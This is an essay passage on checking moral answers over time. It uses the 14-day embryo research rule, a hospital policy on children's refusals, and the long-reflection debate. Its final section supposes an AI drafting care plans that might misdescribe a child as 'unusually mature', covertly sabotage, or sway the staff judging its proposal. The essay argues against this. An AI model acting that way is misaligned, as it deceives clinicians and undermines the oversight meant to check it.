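The formula also accounts for only one line of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds evidence for a second, and points out that people with the same politics can differ in how much they trust institutions such as public health agencies. Trust in doctors may divide people over children's refusals more than politics does. If so, a formula that balanced left and right could approve an answer that nearly everyone who distrusts doctors would reject.

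### Why agreement between camps could reject a correct moral idea

Suppose a similar review took place in Britain in 1780, with sugar merchants in one camp, Quakers in the other, and no enslaved people among the raters. A proposal to abolish the slave trade gets 1 from every Quaker and 0 from every merchant, like Note A. The formula gives it a helpfulness of 0.30 and treats the rest of its support as Quaker bias. A proposal for slightly better rations on slave ships gets 0.65 from both camps, like Note B, and passes.

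The formula doesn't distinguish between a camp rejecting an answer because the answer is biased and rejecting it because the camp is wrong. On a factual question, both camps can at least check the same source. But a correct moral answer may require one camp to give up money, power or a belief it has held for generations, which gives that camp a strong reason to rate it badly. The bigger the change an answer requires, the less likely it is to win support from both sides.

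AI systems that learn from such a formula might stop proposing these answers. Li and colleagues warn that AI-written notes could converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. In ethics, the content could become bland too, and a hospital would receive many versions of "listen carefully to the child".

Agreement between opponents is still useful evidence. If parents' groups and children's rights campaigners both support standing-to-be-wrong, it probably isn't just one side's slogan. But the hospital shouldn't require such agreement for an answer to pass. It could reserve eight of the 32 places at the mini-public for answers that one camp rated highly and another rejected, provided the ethicists found no fatal flaw in them. In Britain in 1780, abolition could have taken one of those places, and the merchants would have had to give written reasons for rejecting it.

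## Checking an answer over years and decades

Some checking has to happen long after people have accepted an answer. A hospital that adopts standing-to-be-wrong after a staged review still won't know how children fare under it. A nine-year-old whose refusal the doctors honour this year will be nineteen before she can say, as an adult, whether she is glad they did. People have been arguing for 47 years about one such answer, the rule that scientists may not grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days.

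### The 14-day rule

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. IVF let laboratories keep living human embryos, and people disagreed deeply about what scientists should be allowed to do with them. Some thought an embryo had the moral status of a person, while others thought the benefits of embryo research could justify it.

A US government ethics board proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, after holding eleven hearings in nine cities and receiving more than 2,000 documents from the public, according to Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021) in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. The board chose 14 days because an embryo in the womb has normally finished implanting by then. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018) point out in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* that 14 days seemed like plenty of time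 when keeping embryos alive at all was a challenge.

In Britain, a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock arrived at the same number but emphasised that the primitive streak, a forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, appears on about the fifteenth day. In its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the majority recommended making it a crime to experiment on an embryo after day 14. Three members opposed all experiments on embryos. They thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it, and they predicted that any time limit would erode.

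After six more years of public discussion, Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Research on an embryo has to stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The Act also set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

For the next 26 years the rule stopped nobody, because researchers couldn't keep embryos alive for much more than a week. Matthews and colleagues observe that supporters of research had lost little by agreeing to it, while opponents of research had given up the complete ban they wanted. The rule's survival over those years is therefore weak evidence that it was good.

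According to the bioethicist Françoise Baylis, teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days in 2016 and ended the experiments because of the rule. The British team cited the Act, and the American team, which had no such law to obey, cited the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). Scientists began to question the limit once it started to restrict their research.

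The first re-examination of the rule left it unchanged. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, held a workshop that December. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*, the workshop found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments, and the Council's former chair thought Parliament would want a much clearer scientific case for changing it. Warnock (2017) also wanted to keep the rule for the time being, even though scientists had persuaded her that two or three extra days could teach them a surprising amount. She called this timidity and said it had "everything to do with politics". Opponents had always warned of a slippery slope, and changing the rule as soon as the technique arrived would seem to prove them right.

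Scientists changed their own guidelines first, when the ISSCR took longer experiments off its list of prohibited research on 26 May 2021. The working group behind the change had debated for 14 months. In *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, its members Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021) report that most of them favoured a longer limit, some dissented, and all eventually agreed to lift the ban. A project could now go to a specialised review if local law allowed it and the public broadly supported it. Baylis objected that the society had dropped the rule before holding the public conversation it recommended, and that such a conversation might just as well have favoured a shorter limit.

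The HFEA's board followed in November 2024, recommending that Parliament allow research up to 28 days. Each project would have to justify the number of days it needed. *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* gives the board's reasons. The board argued that researchers could learn things from older embryos that they can't learn from younger ones, and that if research on an embryo is lawful, it is ethical to learn as much as possible from each one. It also cited surveys suggesting that most people would accept a longer limit under strict regulation.

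Parliament hasn't changed the law, and in December 2026 it was still a crime in Britain to culture a human embryo past day 14. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, a minister said the government had no time to reform the Act in that session. On 8 December the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finished a much larger review and recommended a maximum of 30 days, with a shorter limit, enforceable by the HFEA, for each project.

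### Comparing the new limit with the old reasons

Warnock's committee recorded its reasons for the 14-day limit, so later reviewers can check which of them still hold. One reason was legal certainty. Warnock explained that if the law had named a stage of development instead, a scientist accused of breaking it could have claimed that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, and a court would have needed experts to decide. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote. Everyone can also count up to 30, so the new proposal would provide the same certainty.

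A longer limit doesn't respect the committee's biological reason for stopping at 14 days, which was that the embryo then starts to develop faster towards having a spinal cord and a central nervous system. The Nuffield Council chose 30 days partly so that researchers could study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. The law's wording would have to change as well as the number. Thompson confirmed in BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) that a longer limit can't work while the Act still mentions the primitive streak. The committee's reason may have been a bad one, but rejecting it is a bigger step than adjusting a figure that Warnock admitted was partly arbitrary, and it needs its own argument.

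The three dissenters' prediction is harder to score. The legal limit has lasted 36 years, which seems to count against their prediction, but critics began asking for a limit twice as long within about two years of the experiments that neared it, which seems to support the dissenters somewhat. If Parliament eventually votes for 30 days, the dissenters' successors will call the change erosion, while its supporters will say it reflects what has been learned. Deciding between these views would require checking whether Parliament answered the original reasons or simply stopped mentioning them.

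### What a long review needs

The first requirement is to accept an answer provisionally. Two members of Warnock's committee wanted to treat surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else, this way. The majority wanted to outlaw agencies that arranged it. The two thought it was too early for a final decision, because surrogacy had only recently become prominent and public opinion was not yet fully formed. They proposed licensing a few non-profit agencies and watching the results, and asked that "the door be left slightly ajar". A hospital could similarly adopt standing-to-be-wrong on one ward for five years, after which the policy would lapse unless the hospital's committee renewed it.

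That gives the policy a fixed review date. The ISSCR re-evaluates its guidelines about every five years. The Act has no such timetable, and Parliament has updated it by statute only once, in 2008. The HFEA published its proposals for reform in 2023 and was still waiting three years later. However, people can also rush to meet a fixed date. Clark and colleagues explain that their group acted in 2021 partly because the next revision was five years away, and this helped produce the order of events that Baylis complained about. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand what happens if its reviewers aren't ready. If a rule protects someone, keeping it in force is usually the safer default.

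The hospital should start with uses it can reverse. Nobody can undo an experiment on an embryo, but a regulator can license three projects before it licenses thirty. The ward could begin with refusals that do little harm, such as a child's refusal to hide her feeding tube under her clothes, and leave chemotherapy until later. Easy cases may not predict hard ones, though, since a girl who chooses sensibly about a feeding tube may still not understand what dying means.

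The hospital also needs to decide, before results come in, what would make it stop the policy. It might suspend the policy if pairs of clinicians disagree about a child's standing in more than a third of cases. Without such a rule, supporters can explain away every bad result, and opponents can treat any one of them as a reason to stop. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If each year's data are independent and a harmless policy has a 5% chance of looking harmful in any one year, the chance that it looks harmful at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the ten-year figure near 5%, the committee would need a threshold that a harmless policy has only a 0.5% chance of crossing each year. That makes real harm harder to detect, so a child's death should trigger an investigation even if the threshold hasn't been crossed.

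### When the judges change along with the answer

Even in a well-designed long-term review, the judges' values change while they wait, partly because of the answer they are judging. A two-day panel mostly avoids this problem.

In Britain, for example, just over 6,000 patients had IVF in 1991 and more than 52,000 did in 2023, according to the HFEA's briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026). About one in 32 British babies is now conceived through IVF. People who judge embryo research today grew up with the results of the system that Warnock's committee designed. In an essay on its 2016 workshop, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted that IVF and embryo research no longer seem as uncanny to most people as they did in the 1970s, and warned that the relationship between social norms and moral norms is always problematic.

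In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body recommending extension*, Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics in Oslo, suspects that the 14-day rule was never really a moral limit and only marked what the public would accept at the time. Public opinion changes with familiarity and information, and much of the information about future benefits comes from the scientists who want the limit changed.

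Later approval can still be evidence. In 1978 nobody knew whether IVF children would be healthy, and people who dropped their objections after seeing millions of healthy ones had learned something. Familiarity also doesn't always produce approval. Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, told the Lords that surrogacy no longer raises eyebrows, but that looking into it again had left her less certain how to reform the law on it.

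A hospital could use comparison groups to try to separate learning from habit. Suppose 40% of the staff approve of standing-to-be-wrong when the ward adopts it, and 70% approve ten years later. At similar hospitals that never adopted it, approval rises from 40% to 55%, so half the 30-point increase would probably have happened anyway as attitudes to children changed. Researchers then give the staff at those hospitals a full record of the ward's ten years, including the deaths, and their approval rises to 65%. The evidence therefore seems to account for another 10 points. The last 5 could come from habit, or from experience that no written record conveys, such as watching a frightened child realise that her doctors are listening.

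The comparison groups have also formed habits. Staff at the other hospitals have spent the same ten years overriding children and may have grown used to it. The problem is worse when comparing countries with different laws. Germany and Italy ban research on human embryos, so their citizens have had less exposure to it than the British, but they have also lived with a ban, and their countries differ from Britain in many other ways. A language model trained only on old text could stand in for judges from before the change. It would be free of later habits, but it would reproduce the prejudices of its period.

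Asking the people most affected also has a flaw, because it leaves out anyone who died as a result of the decision. Suppose doctors honour the wishes of 100 children who refuse treatment, five die as a result, and 90 of the survivors say as adults that they are glad. A survey of the survivors will show about 95% satisfaction, so the committee has to count the five deaths separately.

Written predictions are less prone to this drift than attitudes are. Before the trial begins, supporters and opponents can write down what they expect to happen, such as how many children will later reverse a refusal or how often parents will go to court. In ten years anyone can check those numbers against the results, whatever they have come to think about children's rights. The committee would still have to decide how much each result matters, and its members might weigh the same number of deaths differently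 than their predecessors did.

### The dispute over waiting

If checking an answer takes decades, people could delay any choice that can't be undone. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes such a delay for all of humanity, called the long reflection. People would first make themselves safe from extinction and then reflect for as long as they needed, perhaps centuries. The main attraction of waiting is that people can still choose later, which an irreversible mistake would prevent.

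The economist Robin Hanson criticized the idea in a 2021 blog post. He pointed out that big changes usually come from many small choices that nobody coordinates, and that within a few decades they are often too difficult to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require someone with enough power over everyone else to be, in effect, a world government. That government could itself make the irreversible mistake. It would also decide who took part in the reflection and which views they heard, so the pause might entrench the values of whoever controlled it.

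Delay can also lead to preventable deaths, since around 60 million people die every year and better medicine or safer technology could save some of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), calculated that for a utilitarian who counts all possible future people equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. But he noted that people who care mainly about those already alive have much more reason to hurry. So whether to wait depends partly on how much possible future people count, which is another open ethical question that nobody can settle before deciding whether to wait.

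Some choices can't wait for a long review. A sixteen-year-old who refuses a third round of chemotherapy needs a decision within days. Sending her case to a ten-year review would mean deciding it under the existing policy.

Whether a hospital should review an answer for ten years before adopting it as policy can depend on whether the policy is reversible. Suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being right, a right answer produces 1 unit of benefit per year of use, and irreversibly adopting a wrong one does 50 units of harm. The review never rejects a right answer and catches 60% of wrong ones. Reviewing first has an expected loss of 13 units, made up of 7 in missed benefits (70% × 10) and 6 in harm from wrong answers that get through (30% × 40% × 50). Adopting the answer immediately has an expected loss of 15 (30% × 50), so reviewing first is slightly better. Now suppose the hospital can reverse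 the policy and would notice a mistake after 4 units of harm. The expected loss from immediate adoption falls to 1.2 (30% × 4), and waiting ten years would be a bad decision because it would still lose 7 units in missed benefits.

The numbers are hard to estimate. Norah Fogarty, who researches human embryos at King's College London, says that scientists need to study embryos beyond 14 days because miscarriages and congenital conditions arise at those later stages. Smajdor replies that any benefits are "profoundly speculative" and recalls that scientists once promised that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases. If Fogarty is right, every year of delay leaves some families without help. But Smajdor's objection suggests a useful check. Reviewers can compare what researchers promised in earlier debates with what they delivered.

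### What an AI system should do in the meantime

Suppose the hospital uses Claude to draft care plans while its committee is still reviewing standing-to-be-wrong. If Claude has good arguments that the proposed policy is right and the current age limit is wrong, it should give them to the committee openly, along with the best objections it knows. It should still follow the current age limit when drafting care plans, and it should not describe a nine-year-old as "unusually mature" to make her refusal more likely to count.

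Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to reach new and controversial conclusions when it reasons about ethics, but to keep a very strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with values that most people share, such as opposition to murder and lying, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step seems. Where Claude understands an ethical question better than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate argument to help them understand it better too.

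This would have restrained even an AI system that was right about slavery in 1780, though not completely. Under the constitution, Claude can refuse to take part in something it considers wrong and can say why, so such a system could have declined to plan a slave voyage and argued for abolition, but it could not have secretly sabotaged the ship. Anthropic admits that ruling out such actions means ruling them out even when they would be good. It accepts that drawback because people can't yet verify whether an AI system's values and judgment are good enough to trust. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistake everywhere at once, while a misguided doctor affects one ward.

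Restraint also protects the review. If Claude proposed the policy and then spent ten years advising the nurses who have to judge it, their approval would partly reflect its influence. Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot hardly changed voters' opinions of a basic income, but nobody has tested the effect over ten years. The hospital could have a different AI system advise the staff during the trial and keep records of their conversations with both systems.

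In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should ever give AI. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

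Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but standing-to-be-wrong would test it. An AI system that read a child's file and rated her standing would be completing a task, but its rating could determine whether she receives chemotherapy. The hospital might have two clinicians make their own ratings before seeing the ones the system suggests. If clinicians stopped making these assessments, after ten years few of them would have the experience to tell whether the system was making them well.
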